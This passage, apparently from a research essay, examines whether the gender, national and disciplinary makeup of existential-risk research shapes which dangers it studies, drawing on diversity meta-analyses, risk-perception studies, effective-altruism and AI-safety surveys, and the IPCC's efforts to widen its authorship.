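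An earlier review by van Dijk and colleagues in 2012 gave similar figures of −0.02 for demographic diversity and 0.05 for job-related diversity. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that people in demographically mixed teams were more likely to sort their colleagues into "us" and "them", which is one reason demographic diversity might not help. Hong and Page had warned of similar problems when they distinguished varied identities from varied methods.

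Some conditions in existential-risk research should favour mixed teams. Wallrich and colleagues found better results for diverse teams when the task required creativity, and in countries where people accept less inequality of power. Complex tasks also favoured cognitive and job-related diversity, but not demographic diversity, though none of these conditions made much difference. Nearly half of the results came from management teams, and only 9% of the demographic results concerned race or ethnicity, so the review is a rough guide to how a mixed group of philosophers and volcanologists would perform.

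Studies of scientific papers look more favourable to diversity because they usually measure citations. *Diversity strengthens competing teams* cites an analysis of more than 9 million papers that associated ethnic diversity among co-authors with a 10.6% gain in impact. But authors from several communities have more colleagues who might cite them, whether or not the paper is better. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* mentions research in which international teams received many citations for work that was less novel than average.

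Evidence from business is also fragile. *A novel framework for increasing research transparency* (2025) tested whether American firms with diverse owners were more likely to report an innovation new to their market, and concluded that such findings are vulnerable to false discovery. This happens when researchers can analyse data in many reasonable ways and some produce a positive result by chance. In 2024 the accounting researchers Jeremiah Green and John Hand studied large American companies and failed to reproduce the consulting firm McKinsey's widely quoted link between diverse executives and higher profits.

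### The white male effect

If background affects how dangerous things seem, a field of mostly white men might misjudge risks even when it studies the right ones. The best-known evidence is the "white male effect". Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) surveyed 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans for *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*. White men rated the risks lower than every other group did, and much lower than white women did, while non-white women and men gave similar ratings. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) found that white men saw less risk than non-white people across 25 environmental hazards.

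The name "white male effect" is misleading, because most white men were not unusual in how they judged risks. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues attributed the pattern mainly to about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low (*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, 2000). They thought this pointed to social and political causes, since a biological difference between the sexes should also appear among non-white people. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* notes that the researchers also found that Asian men resembled white men in their views of certain risks.

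One social explanation is that people with less power and less trust in the authorities have better reason to feel vulnerable. This seems to be part of the answer, but when Satterfield and colleagues controlled for such attitudes, race and gender still predicted people's ratings.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues, in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that people resist evidence of danger when accepting it would threaten their group's standing. The sceptical white men tended to be individualists who disliked egalitarian ideas. Such men often owe their status to business and industry, so they have more to lose if others come to see industry as dangerous. The theory also implies that they should fear some things, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012), a post by Kahan's research group, reports that they do worry about the harm that high business taxes would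 do to society. They look fearless partly because surveys usually ask about pollution and nuclear power.

Slovic co-wrote all four of the main studies, so they are not fully independent of one another, and all four surveyed Americans. In Sweden in 2011, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid found no real difference between men and women in how much risk they saw, though people of foreign background saw more risk than other Swedes. They suggested that greater equality between the sexes might explain the lack of a gender gap.

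### Worried white men

Existential-risk researchers rate the risk of extinction much higher than most people do, although the white male effect alone would suggest that they underrate danger. There are probably two reasons for their higher estimates.

The sceptics in the surveys were politically conservative, in the sense that they defended hierarchy and free enterprise, while most effective altruists lean left. Few people in the field are therefore likely to belong to the sceptical 30%, although effective altruism's libertarian minority may share the sceptics' individualism.

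Second, people who think extinction is very unlikely rarely make a career of studying it, so those who do will be worried whatever their race or gender. The field's high estimates of extinction risk therefore can't show whether white men in general are more or less worried about it than other people.

Selection by worry should also have made the field less male than the pool of people with suitable training. Suppose that pool contains 750 men and 250 women, and that 10% of the men and 20% of the women think extinction is a serious risk. The worried group would then contain 75 men and 50 women, making it 60% male. But about 75% of the field's authors are men. Either women with this training are no more worried about extinction than their male colleagues, or something such as a lack of personal contacts or the difficulty of changing career discourages the worried women more than the worried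 men.

Kahan's theory might still predict which dangers the field would play down. Researchers who hope that technology will transform humanity could be slow to accept that it is dangerous, yet many of them consider AI the greatest danger. The theory could explain their fear by the status it gives people with the technical skill to make AI safe, but then it would explain both worry and complacency, and neither could count as evidence for it. A better test would ask researchers to rate several dangers and how much they would dislike the remedy for each, then check whether they gave lower ratings to dangers whose remedies they disliked.

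### Who worries about AI

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This is consistent with the white male effect, but an expert may expect AI to cause unemployment or discrimination without expecting a catastrophe.

Worry about AI also varies between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Italy, Australia and Brazil were also among the most worried countries, so the divide isn't simply between English-speaking countries and the rest. This variation suggests that a more international field would not automatically be more worried about AI. If South Korean researchers resembled the South Korean public,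 recruiting them might bring in more sceptics.

AI researchers from different regions have also disagreed about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was about 30 years among those who had been undergraduates in Asia and about 74 among those who had been undergraduates in North America. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI was 5%. These researchers were not chosen for their interest in extinction, so breaking down their answers by gender and region would be a better test than any comparison within existential-risk research. The sample would still be somewhat skewed, since people who strongly fear AI may avoid working on it.

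### What carries over to a small field

Who researchers are most strongly affects what they study when the topic concerns people like them. In their working paper, Koning and colleagues limited their argument to areas such as medicine, where physical differences between groups matter. An asteroid impact or an escaped AI system would threaten everyone, so there is less reason to expect women to study them differently from men. Research on who would starve after a harvest failure, or who would be left out of a shelter, is more like medicine.

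An effect as large as the one in patents would change a small literature only slightly. Suppose that 10% of men's papers on existential risk and 13.5% of women's dealt with the vulnerability of particular groups. If women had written half of the 1,105 papers that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, instead of a quarter, about ten more would have dealt with that subject. Ten papers are not negligible in so small a field, but a funder could get them more quickly by commissioning them.

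The effect would also be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 10% from 13.5%, researchers would need about 1,300 papers by men and 1,300 by women, more than twice the whole reviewed literature. Koning and his colleagues had more than 440,000 patents. Finding no difference between the topics of men and women in existential-risk research would therefore mean little, and a large difference could easily come from one productive group.

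Surveying people outside the field could avoid this problem. Researchers could give thousands of doctoral students in philosophy, computer science, public health and disaster studies the same short description of the field and ask them to list the dangers they would study. If their lists differed by discipline but not by gender or nationality, that would support the defenders who want to recruit by method. If students from countries with recent famines listed dangers that nobody else did, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

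## Whether existential-risk research has missed risks because of its makeup

The critics' third claim about knowledge is that existential-risk research has overlooked dangers because its researchers are so alike. Testing this requires checking, for each supposed omission, whether the subject was really missing, who raised it, and whether that person's background or training differed from the field's usual one. A danger described as missing may be on every researcher's list but get little study, or specialists elsewhere may already study it under another name. Both cases are less serious than one in which nobody in the field thought of the danger.

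### Nuclear war

Existential-risk research has not overlooked nuclear war, though it looks like the most glaring gap. None of the ten clusters in the review by Jehn and colleagues covers it, even though scholars have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. But nuclear war was Bostrom's main historical example in 2002, and it is among the eight hazards that Sepasspour found most often in 31 books and 7 reports, according to *What could go wrong?*, in which a scientist in the field surveys lists of catastrophes.

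Jehn and colleagues think their review contains little on nuclear war because that research is older than existential-risk research and has been a separate field since 1945. Only a few papers connect the two. In one of them, Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) calculated that no country needs more than 100 nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and that keeping to that limit would make a nuclear winter less likely.

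The field's demographics explain little of this, since nuclear scholarship was also mostly male for decades. A shortage of political scientists better explains a related gap, the lack of papers on war between great powers.

Even an organization with members from almost every country can take a narrow view of existential risk. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of existential threats. AI, synthetic biology and super-eruptions hardly appeared, if at all. But UN documents reflect what governments want to negotiate, which may differ from what researchers in their countries would choose to study.

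### Extreme climate change and ecological collapse

Climate change is the second-largest subject in the field's literature, so researchers have hardly missed it. Critics have a better case that the field has neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. Jehn and colleagues found that most of the literature's climate papers came from existential-risk researchers, and few from climate researchers considering existential risk.

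Yet climate researchers and economists had already written about extinction. The Stern Review (2006), a British government report on the economics of climate change, gave possible human extinction as one morally acceptable reason to put less weight on the future. Martin Weitzman published a well-known paper on catastrophic warming in 2009. Nicholas Stern and Weitzman were male economists from Britain and the United States, so they came from a discipline that already supplied the field with researchers and from the countries that dominate it. The field could have taken up their ideas without changing its makeup.

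Other research communities have the same gap. Luke Kemp and several co-authors argued in 2022 that climate science as a whole had paid too little attention to extreme warming. McLaughlin (2023) asked why scholars of climate justice rarely discuss existential risk and concluded that their work already aims to prevent the worst outcomes. Climate justice is close to what Jones wants existential-risk researchers to study, so studying it wouldn't necessarily have drawn more attention to extinction.

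Ecological collapse is a clearer omission. Jehn and colleagues call it "surprisingly under-researched" from the field's point of view, given how likely and how large its consequences could be. Their data also include little research on asteroids and comets, but with good reason, because research has shown that a large impact is unlikely any time soon.

Bodies outside the field's main institutes give ecological collapse more weight. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) reported a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers in between. The experts judged three of 40 risks to be potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and humans' loss of power. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has separate chapters on ecological collapse,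 catastrophic climate change and the stability of the Earth system, but its only chapter on AI is about military decisions.

Existential-risk researchers have identified ecological collapse as a risk but have studied it little. Ord's list in *The Precipice* includes environmental damage, and Sepasspour names ecosystem collapse, as do Avin and others (2018). Jehn and colleagues suggest that the subject has been neglected because, like nuclear war, it already had a large research community of its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because climate change had one too and still became a major subject in existential-risk research.

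A shortage of ecologists is another plausible reason for the field's limited attention to ecosystems. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is also a plausible reason, since researchers who care most about extinction may give low priority to a disaster that people would probably survive. Both reasons concern training and philosophical outlook, and nobody has shown that women, or researchers from poorer countries, with the same training would have paid more attention to ecosystems.

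### Slow collapse

Critics also say that the field pays more attention to sudden disasters than to collapses that build up slowly from several interacting stresses. This was fair in the early years, when researchers mostly assessed one hazard at a time. Climate research has since moved towards the critics' view, and most papers on how warming could cause a global catastrophe now describe several stresses that make each other worse rather than a single fatal blow. Richards and others (2021) traced the links between these stresses and identified food insecurity as the most worrying.

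Many of the people who raised the subject already worked in the field. David Manheim argued in 2020 that the complexity of modern societies is a danger because complex systems tend to be fragile. In 2023, Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre connected existential risk with research on societal collapse. His colleague Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2025 that it would be hard for any single disaster to kill everyone, because some people would survive somewhere. He worried more about failures that spread through power and food supplies and leave the survivors exposed to the next disaster.

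The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a similar argument about AI in 2024, calling for more attention to "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken societies until they collapse permanently. Her work complicates the common criticism that philosophers have made the field narrow.

These cases suggest that the field can correct itself but may do so slowly. Disaster researchers already distinguished a hazard from people's vulnerability to it, and adopting that distinction earlier might have saved the field some years. It is impossible to say how many, because the early field was too small to study many subjects properly.

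### The most male group and its new subject

Men make up about 85% of authors on the food-security papers, the highest share in the review, yet these papers introduced one of the field's newest subjects. They are therefore the hardest papers to explain if the field's omissions are due to its gender makeup.

Scientists had warned since the 1980s that a nuclear winter could cause famine, but before 2015 existential-risk researchers had written little about how to feed the survivors. That year Denkenberger and Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of many foods that people could still produce after a catastrophe, and Baum and others set out ways to make the food system more resilient. Most later papers in the cluster build on these two. They cover how to get food from leaves, microbes and chemical synthesis, and how well islands such as New Zealand would cope. The term "global catastrophic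 infrastructure loss" also comes from these papers, and refers to events, such as a solar storm, that destroy electricity grids around the world.

The new subject more likely came from the mix of disciplines behind one of the founding papers than from gender or nationality. The same goes for work on smaller volcanic eruptions, which Cremer and Kemp accused Ord of neglecting. In 2021 Lara Mani, a volcanologist at the Cambridge centre, and two co-authors showed that such eruptions could have catastrophic effects. Mani's training is a simpler explanation for this work than her gender, since volcanologists know which eruptions could block a shipping strait or cut undersea cables.

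A male group can succeed and still have blind spots within its subject. Jehn and colleagues identify four themes in the food papers: threats to the food system, definitions, resilient foods and refuges. Who would get the food isn't among them. Women, or people who had lived through a famine, might have started with that question, but so might a male economist who studied famines.

### What the 2024 horizon scan found

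In a horizon scan, experts nominate emerging dangers and then choose the most important. Dal Prá and others published one in 2024 that asked 32 scientists which global issues were "flying under the radar", in the words of *What could go wrong?*, whose writer took part. They proposed 96 and cut them to 15:

| Broad subject | Dangers on the final list |
|---|---|
| Climate and ecology | Mass displacement; extreme heat; a weakening ocean carbon sink; political radicalisation as ecosystems deteriorate; sudden warming if a scheme to dim sunlight fails |
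| Weapons and AI | AI in nuclear weapons systems; AI in bioengineering arms races; autonomous weapons; AI-generated falsehoods |
| Government and knowledge | Weakening state capacity; surveillance states; a declining ability to make decisions from accurate information |
| Food, trade and infrastructure | Cascading failures in the food system; the loss of major trade hubs; chains of satellite collisions |

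Few of these would surprise the critics. Cremer and Kemp had used the failure of a sunlight-dimming scheme as an example three years earlier, and it was already on the 2018 list by Avin and others. The scan is therefore evidence against the claim that insiders can't see beyond a short list of sudden disasters. When asked for neglected dangers, they named many of the slow and political ones that critics accuse them of ignoring. If those dangers still get little research, the more likely causes are funding, career incentives and judgments about priorities.

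The scan is weaker evidence that insiders notice everything, because there was no second panel of people with different backgrounds, whose proposals might have overlapped little with the first panel's 96. Majority voting also works against the proposals that diversity should add. If only one member of a panel has seen a danger close up, the other 31 may vote for something more familiar. Comparing the 81 rejected proposals with the 15 selected would be one way to check for this.

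*Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a report by the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, gives some idea of which risks another group would choose. Its researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed experts on 302 hazards, and picked ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten include volcanic aerosols, deadly pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the report treats climate change and AI as forces that affect many hazards at once. Three others, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms and faults in internet-connected devices, are on none of the standard lists in existential-risk research. Some overlap with those lists is unsurprising, because a literature review on this subject would probably include the field's own work.

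The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of about 900 people from business, government, universities and civil society differed more from existential-risk research. It identified inequality as a force that worsens many other risks, while existential-risk researchers rarely list it as a danger in its own right. But the people the Forum consults are hardly marginalised, so this contrast doesn't show that marginalised people notice more. The Forum also asked how risks affect each other, which would lead almost anyone towards causes such as inequality.

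### Who gives priority to the long-term future

Surveys of effective altruists offer a different test. If people's backgrounds influence which dangers seem important, respondents with different backgrounds should rank causes differently.

*EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, by Elsey and Moss, uses about 3,000 people's ratings of causes on a five-point scale in the 2022 Effective Altruism Survey. For each person, Elsey and Moss subtracted the average rating of "neartermist" causes, such as global poverty and mental health, from the average rating of longtermist causes, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant, and found that respondents who were highly engaged in effective altruism, male, white or younger leaned more towards longtermist causes.

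Engagement had the largest associations. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their top rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to neartermist ones. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%. The association with being white was slight. Men also gave more support to ideas that favour longtermism, including the idea that it is acceptable to back projects with a low chance of a huge benefit. So the men in this survey gave more weight to extreme risks, which is the reverse of the white male effect.

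The 2024 survey had about 1,850 ratings and a new question about how to divide the movement's resources:

| Group | Longtermist causes | Near-term causes that help people |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Less engaged | 29.7% | 45.8% |

Being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to longtermist causes, and age and ethnicity had no substantial association with it. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the results, reports that women and non-binary people tended to rate climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, but that these effects were small compared with the effect of engagement. The 2022 result came from a score that the survey team did not calculate in 2024, so the demographic associations did not necessarily shrink between the two surveys.

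These results give the critics some support. Women's slightly higher ratings for climate change fit the idea that a more gender-balanced field would worry more about it. But differences this small could not by themselves explain why a whole literature would neglect a subject. Most respondents also work outside existential-risk research, and researchers' views might differ from theirs.

The regressions may understate the influence of gender and race. They compare men and women who are equally engaged, so they leave out any effect that comes through engagement. If the movement's social life puts women off, for example, fewer women become highly engaged, and those who do may be the ones who already agree with its priorities. Their views would then resemble the men's partly because women who disagreed were less likely to stay.

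Whether geography matters is also unresolved. The survey team dropped a comparison between Americans and everyone else because a few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines, accounted for the difference. This hints that members in poorer countries may see things differently, though there were few respondents there.

Ballan also reports that people who thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts gave AI risk a lower priority. In 2022, 23% of respondents favoured such deference and 46% opposed it. A critic could conclude that the community ignores outside knowledge, while a defender could answer that people who deferred to experts ten years ago would have started worrying about AI much later. The correlation fits both accounts, and people of any gender or nationality could hold either attitude to experts.

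### Agreeing and staying

The strong link between engagement and longtermism has two main explanations. People who already agree with the movement's leading members may be more likely to stay and become engaged, or people who stay may gradually adopt the views of those around them. Both may happen at once.

A single survey can't show whether neartermists left at a higher rate or changed their minds. Suppose 1,000 people join, 400 favouring longtermist causes and 600 favouring neartermist ones. In one case, nobody changes their mind, but 360 longtermists and only 240 neartermists stay. In the other, 60% of each group stay, leaving 240 longtermists and 360 neartermists, and then 120 of those neartermists become longtermists. In both cases, a survey a few years later would find 600 people, 360 (60%) of them longtermists.

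If people leave the movement because they disagree with it, recruiting more widely would achieve little until members could disagree more easily. If people instead change their minds after joining, newcomers with different priorities might soon give them up, although some may do so because they have heard good arguments.

Only surveying the same people more than once can separate the two explanations. Rethink Priorities could compare the same people's priorities in 2022 and 2024, as it did with their politics. But most of the earlier respondents did not reappear, and the answers of those who left over a disagreement would matter most. A study would also need to follow some people outside effective altruism, because progress in AI since late 2022 has worried many people who have never heard of the movement.

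### Women's views in AI safety

A 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, covered about 125 alignment researchers at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Eighteen percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio recruited almost all of the researchers through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

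Women in the survey were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them, and to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics. They were more likely to want the field to be more multidisciplinary. AE Studio concluded that the field should try to recruit more well-qualified women.

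This would be direct evidence for the critics if the sample were larger. Men made up 84% of it and outnumbered women by almost nine to one, so it included only about a dozen women. If 55% of alignment researchers held some opinion, regardless of gender, about 92% of random groups of 12 researchers would include between four and nine who held it. A modest gap between the men and the women could therefore easily be chance. AE Studio also describes its work as exploratory, and comparing the sexes on many questions is likely to produce a few apparent differences by chance.

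The whole sample's answers may be more important. More than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although they had expected their colleagues to be unenthusiastic. Most of these people were men. They also tended to think that existing research did not cover the plausible approaches well, and some described their community as insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. AE Studio has an interest in this conclusion because it specialises in neglected approaches. But if the answers are representative, many men in the field already share the critics' view and may keep quiet because each thinks the others disagree.

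In a larger sample, 719 applicants to two cohorts of the MATS fellowship in 2024 gave their gender and the research directions that interested them. Men's largest lead in interest over women was in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers, while women's largest lead was in AI governance. A larger share of women than men were also interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, and this fits AE Studio's finding about coexistence.

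The explanation suggested alongside the figures is that the gap reflects earlier training. About 80% of software engineers and physicists are men, while about 60% of people in the humanities are women. If this explanation is right, a man and a woman with the same degree should have similar interests, but nobody has published that comparison. Even if training explains the gap, recruiting more women might lead to more work on governance, because it would bring in more people with humanities degrees.

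Selection could then reduce this variety. For the empirical research track of its 2026 cohort, MATS reduced applicants' scores for research skills by 15% if their experience was in an adjacent area and by 40% if in a distant one. Research skills counted for half of the total, so an applicant with a raw score of 80 would earn 40 points with directly relevant experience but only 24 with distant experience. This makes sense for a short fellowship whose mentors need people who can start at once, but it favours applicants whose training resembles the mentors' own.

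### A study that could settle it

The best test would repeat the horizon scan with panels that vary gender and nationality separately from training. The organisers would recruit people who had never worked on existential risk, since the field's own members already know its list of dangers. Some panels would have the field's usual mix of gender, nationality and training. Others would have the usual training but consist mostly of women and people from low- and middle-income countries. A third group would keep the usual mix of gender and nationality but replace philosophers and computer scientists with ecologists, historians and disaster researchers. A fourth would differ from the field in both respects.

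Each panel member would list dangers privately before any discussion, and judges from inside and outside the field would rate the lists without knowing who wrote them. The results would favour recruiting by discipline if the panels with different training produced better lists, and would support the critics if the panels that differed only in gender and nationality did. The study would need at least ten panels of each kind, because with only one of each, a single well-read member could decide the result.

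The organisers would also have to find out whether unusual views persist in the field. MATS would be a good place to study this. More than 1,300 people applied to its 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers. Researchers could ask all applicants to list the dangers they consider most important, then ask them again every year for five years, including those who were rejected or dropped out. Applicants who only just got in should resemble those who only just missed out, so if their lists later diverged, the likely cause would be the fellowship and the work it led to.

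The judges would be the weak point of the horizon scan. If they shared the field's assumptions, they might dismiss the most original proposals as implausible, and no experiment could show that they were wrong about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The organisers should therefore publish every proposal, including rejected ones, so that later researchers with different assumptions could reassess them.

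## How climate and disaster assessments widened their authorship

Climate scientists have already tried much of what critics ask of existential-risk research. In 1990 the first report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had about 100 authors, eight of them women. Of the 664 people now writing its seventh assessment, 46% are women and about half are citizens of countries outside the rich world. The panel's records show how a scientific body can widen its membership, but it is harder to tell whether its reports improved as a result.

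### Nomination and selection

The IPCC's authors are volunteers who summarise published research for governments and do no new research for the IPCC. Each set of reports takes five to seven years. Tandon (2023), a journalist at the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* that in the early years people often joined after a phone call from a friend or colleague. The process is much more formal today.

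Author selection begins when the IPCC's member governments agree on the outline of a report. The IPCC then asks governments and several hundred observer organisations, such as the World Meteorological Organization, to nominate experts. The call for the seventh assessment was open for six weeks, according to IPCC Working Group II (2025). Scientists usually apply to a "focal point" in their own country, often the environment ministry or the weather service. Some focal points forward every CV they receive, and others forward only a selection. The sociologist Adam Standring, who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon that in some countries applicants have to be on good terms with the government.

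Researchers whose ministry is unhelpful can apply through an observer organisation instead. One African author did so after hearing nothing from the focal point at home. Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, nominated 27 people for the seventh assessment, and five were appointed. Overall, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 of 3,771 nominees, a similar rate of 18%.

The governments elect a committee of scientists, the Bureau, which makes the final choice of authors. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), it must aim for a range of views and expertise, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. Author teams should include "at least one and normally two or more" people from developing countries. The Bureau must then report to the governments on how far it met these aims. It has no quota for women or for any nationality, and one of its vice-chairs told Tandon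 that expertise comes first.

The Bureau may also appoint people who were not nominated, if it knows their publications. This helps it fill gaps in a team but also lets members choose people they already know. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst who worked on the sixth assessment, says some Bureau members had written papers with people they selected.

Two co-chairs lead each of the three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. There is no similar rule for gender, and by 2023 only three women had ever been co-chairs.

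Authors generally pay for their own travel to meetings, but an IPCC trust fund helps those from developing countries. Who should qualify is disputed. The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026) relayed an expert meeting's suggestion that governments examine whether eligibility should depend on citizenship or residence. For example, a foreign researcher working in Nairobi might need the money more than a Kenyan at a British university.

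The IPCC says in a 2018 factsheet that mixed teams keep reports from being biased towards one group of countries and stop authors from overlooking questions that matter to particular regions. This is almost exactly the critics' argument about knowledge. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (2021), by Standring and Rolf Lidskog, quotes a contributor whose reason was closer to the argument about legitimacy. The contributor said that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on climate change, but it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative.

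### Three decades of author counts

Tandon (2025) gives the figures for 1990 in *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*. For the latest assessment, the IPCC's own count of authors from poorer countries differs from the one by Tandon (2025) in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*:

| Assessment | Women | From developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC) | Working in the "global south" (Carbon Brief) |
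|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 8% | – | 10% |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 33% | 44% | 38% |
| Seventh (due from 2028) | 46% | 51% | 42% |

The last two columns use different definitions. Carbon Brief classifies authors by where they work, and its "global south" covers most of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania, including rich countries such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The IPCC's category also includes economies in transition, most of them formerly communist. It appears to be based on citizenship, because Tandon's own count by citizenship gives 50% for the seventh assessment.

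Saheb counts as Algerian or French depending on the measure used. She was born in Algeria, has French and Algerian citizenship, and lives and works in Paris. French officials warned her that competition for places would be extremely tough, so the Algerian focal point nominated her instead, with France's support. In the seventh assessment, 28 of the 59 authors at British institutions are citizens of other countries.

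The IPCC counts 15.7% of the new authors, or about 104 people, as African, which is not far below Africa's share of the world's population. Tandon found only about 70 working at African institutions, and most of the others are probably Africans employed elsewhere. The poorest countries have gained least from the wider authorship. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income have about half of the world's people but supplied only 14% of the authors in the sixth assessment cycle.

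The share of women rose most sharply between the sixth and seventh assessments, by 13 percentage points. The IPCC's announcement of the new authors gives the share of women in the sixth assessment as 33%. The Gender Action Team gives it as 44%, but this seems to be a slip, because the announcement gives 44% as the share of authors from developing countries. In the new teams, women make up 52% of the authors on impacts, 43% on physical science and 42% on ways to limit climate change.

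American and British institutions employ 17% of the seventh assessment's authors, far below the two countries' share of existential-risk publications. This comparison favours the IPCC, however, because it sets a selected panel against a whole literature. Climate science looks much narrower when judged by its most cited papers. *Voices from global south muted by climate science*, by the German biologists' association VBIO, summarises another Carbon Brief study, which covered the 100 most cited climate papers of 2016–2020 and their roughly 1,300 authors. Some 90% of these authors worked in North America, Europe or Australia, and fewer than 1% in Africa. Only 12 of the papers had a female lead researcher.

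The most cited papers probably make authorship look more concentrated than it is, since researchers at rich universities get attention more easily. Even so, the IPCC's teams are far more international than the research they summarise. An assessment body can therefore become more diverse before its field does, although its authors must then work with literature written by people unlike them.

### Whether the content changed

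The best evidence on content concerns coverage of Indigenous peoples. While the fifth assessment was still in preparation, *Authorship in IPCC AR5 and its implications for content* (Ford, Vanderbilt and Berrang-Ford, 2011) examined the publications of the 309 chapter authors working on climate impacts. Nine of them (2.9%) had published on climate change and Indigenous peoples, and those nine worked on six of the 30 chapters. The paper used these findings to judge how much the finished report was likely to cover the subject.

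Five years later, Ford, Cameron and colleagues examined the published report in *Including indigenous knowledge and experience in IPCC assessment reports*. They found more on Indigenous peoples than in the fourth assessment, but the coverage was general and brief. The report engaged little with Indigenous knowledge systems and largely overlooked the history behind Indigenous peoples' situation.

This is what one would expect from a team with so few specialists, but it does not prove that the shortage caused it. The published literature was also growing, which would give any team more to cite. A better test would compare the six chapters that had a specialist with the 24 that did not, though editors may have assigned specialists to chapters where the subject was already bound to come up.

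The study also measured what the authors had worked on rather than who they were. A white Canadian geographer who had spent years in Inuit communities would count as one of the nine, while an Indigenous glaciologist might not. The result fits the view that a field with a gap should recruit people who know the missing subject, but it doesn't show whether Indigenous authors would have written something different from non-Indigenous specialists.

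Authors from different countries can also have similar training. For *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Esteve Corbera and colleagues collected the CVs of authors who assessed ways to limit climate change for the IPCC's fifth assessment. They found that American and British institutions dominated as training sites, even for authors who formally represented other countries. The IPCC doesn't decide where climate scientists earn their doctorates, and Corbera suggests in *Who writes international climate change reports?* that this concentration of training may be a structural problem beyond the panel's power to solve.

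Such uniformity probably narrows assessments of emissions policy more than assessments of local impacts. A Peruvian economist trained in California may use the same models as her Danish classmates, but she can read Spanish-language research on how farmers near Cuzco get water.

Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias international bodies' reports. Their evidence comes from government comments on the draft summary of the sixth assessment's volume on limiting climate change. If they are right, appointing authors from more countries spreads this influence more evenly but doesn't remove it.

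### Influence inside the author teams

Being on an author team doesn't guarantee much influence over the report. Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, studied the same 279 authors as Corbera and colleagues and identified 44 who were either heavily cited in the report or central to the co-authorship network. Of these, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. About 73% of all fifth-assessment authors were new to the IPCC, compared with only 32% of the 44.

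Hughes and Paterson chose the 44 partly for their citations, so their high citation counts are no surprise. The difference between regions is more informative. Of the 101 authors from the global south, 49% had no publications cited in the report, compared with 12% of the 178 from the north. Hughes and Paterson suggest that the southern authors may have published less, or that their colleagues may have missed their work because it was not in English. The panel also chooses some authors for reasons other than their publications, including regional balance. Whatever the cause, an author whose work is missing from the literature under review has less authority over how the chapter describes that literature.

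Experienced authors have a further advantage. The people who oversee the reports encourage authors to publish papers that fill gaps found during an assessment. Veterans know where the gaps are, have collaborators ready, and can publish in time for the next report, so they write part of the literature that they later assess. Hughes and Paterson give the example of Detlef van Vuuren, who had 73 publications cited in the fifth assessment, 93% of them published after the fourth. This is partly to be expected, since any assessment will mostly cite recent work.

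In Hughes and Paterson's survey, one author from the global South reported feeling "alone" in a chapter team, and another said that the most eminent authors "mainly talked among themselves". Only 62 of the 275 people approached replied, so these accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

An IPCC task group on gender ran a larger survey, for which 533 of 1,520 contributors replied. Most thought that men and women had equal opportunities and had not experienced discrimination themselves. But the women reported many more bad experiences than the men:

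| Experience | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else took credit for their ideas | 40% | 19% |
| Others ignored them because of their gender | 39% | 5% |
| Others patronised them because of their gender | 32% | 4% |
| Someone implied they were there only because of their gender | 29% | 2% |
| Sexual harassment | 8% | 0% |

About two-thirds of those approached did not reply, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. That could inflate every figure, but it would not easily explain why women reported being ignored almost eight times as often as men. That 29% had heard they owed their place to their gender suggests that any visible effort to balance a team may lead colleagues to discount the newcomers' expertise, even when the Bureau chose them for it.

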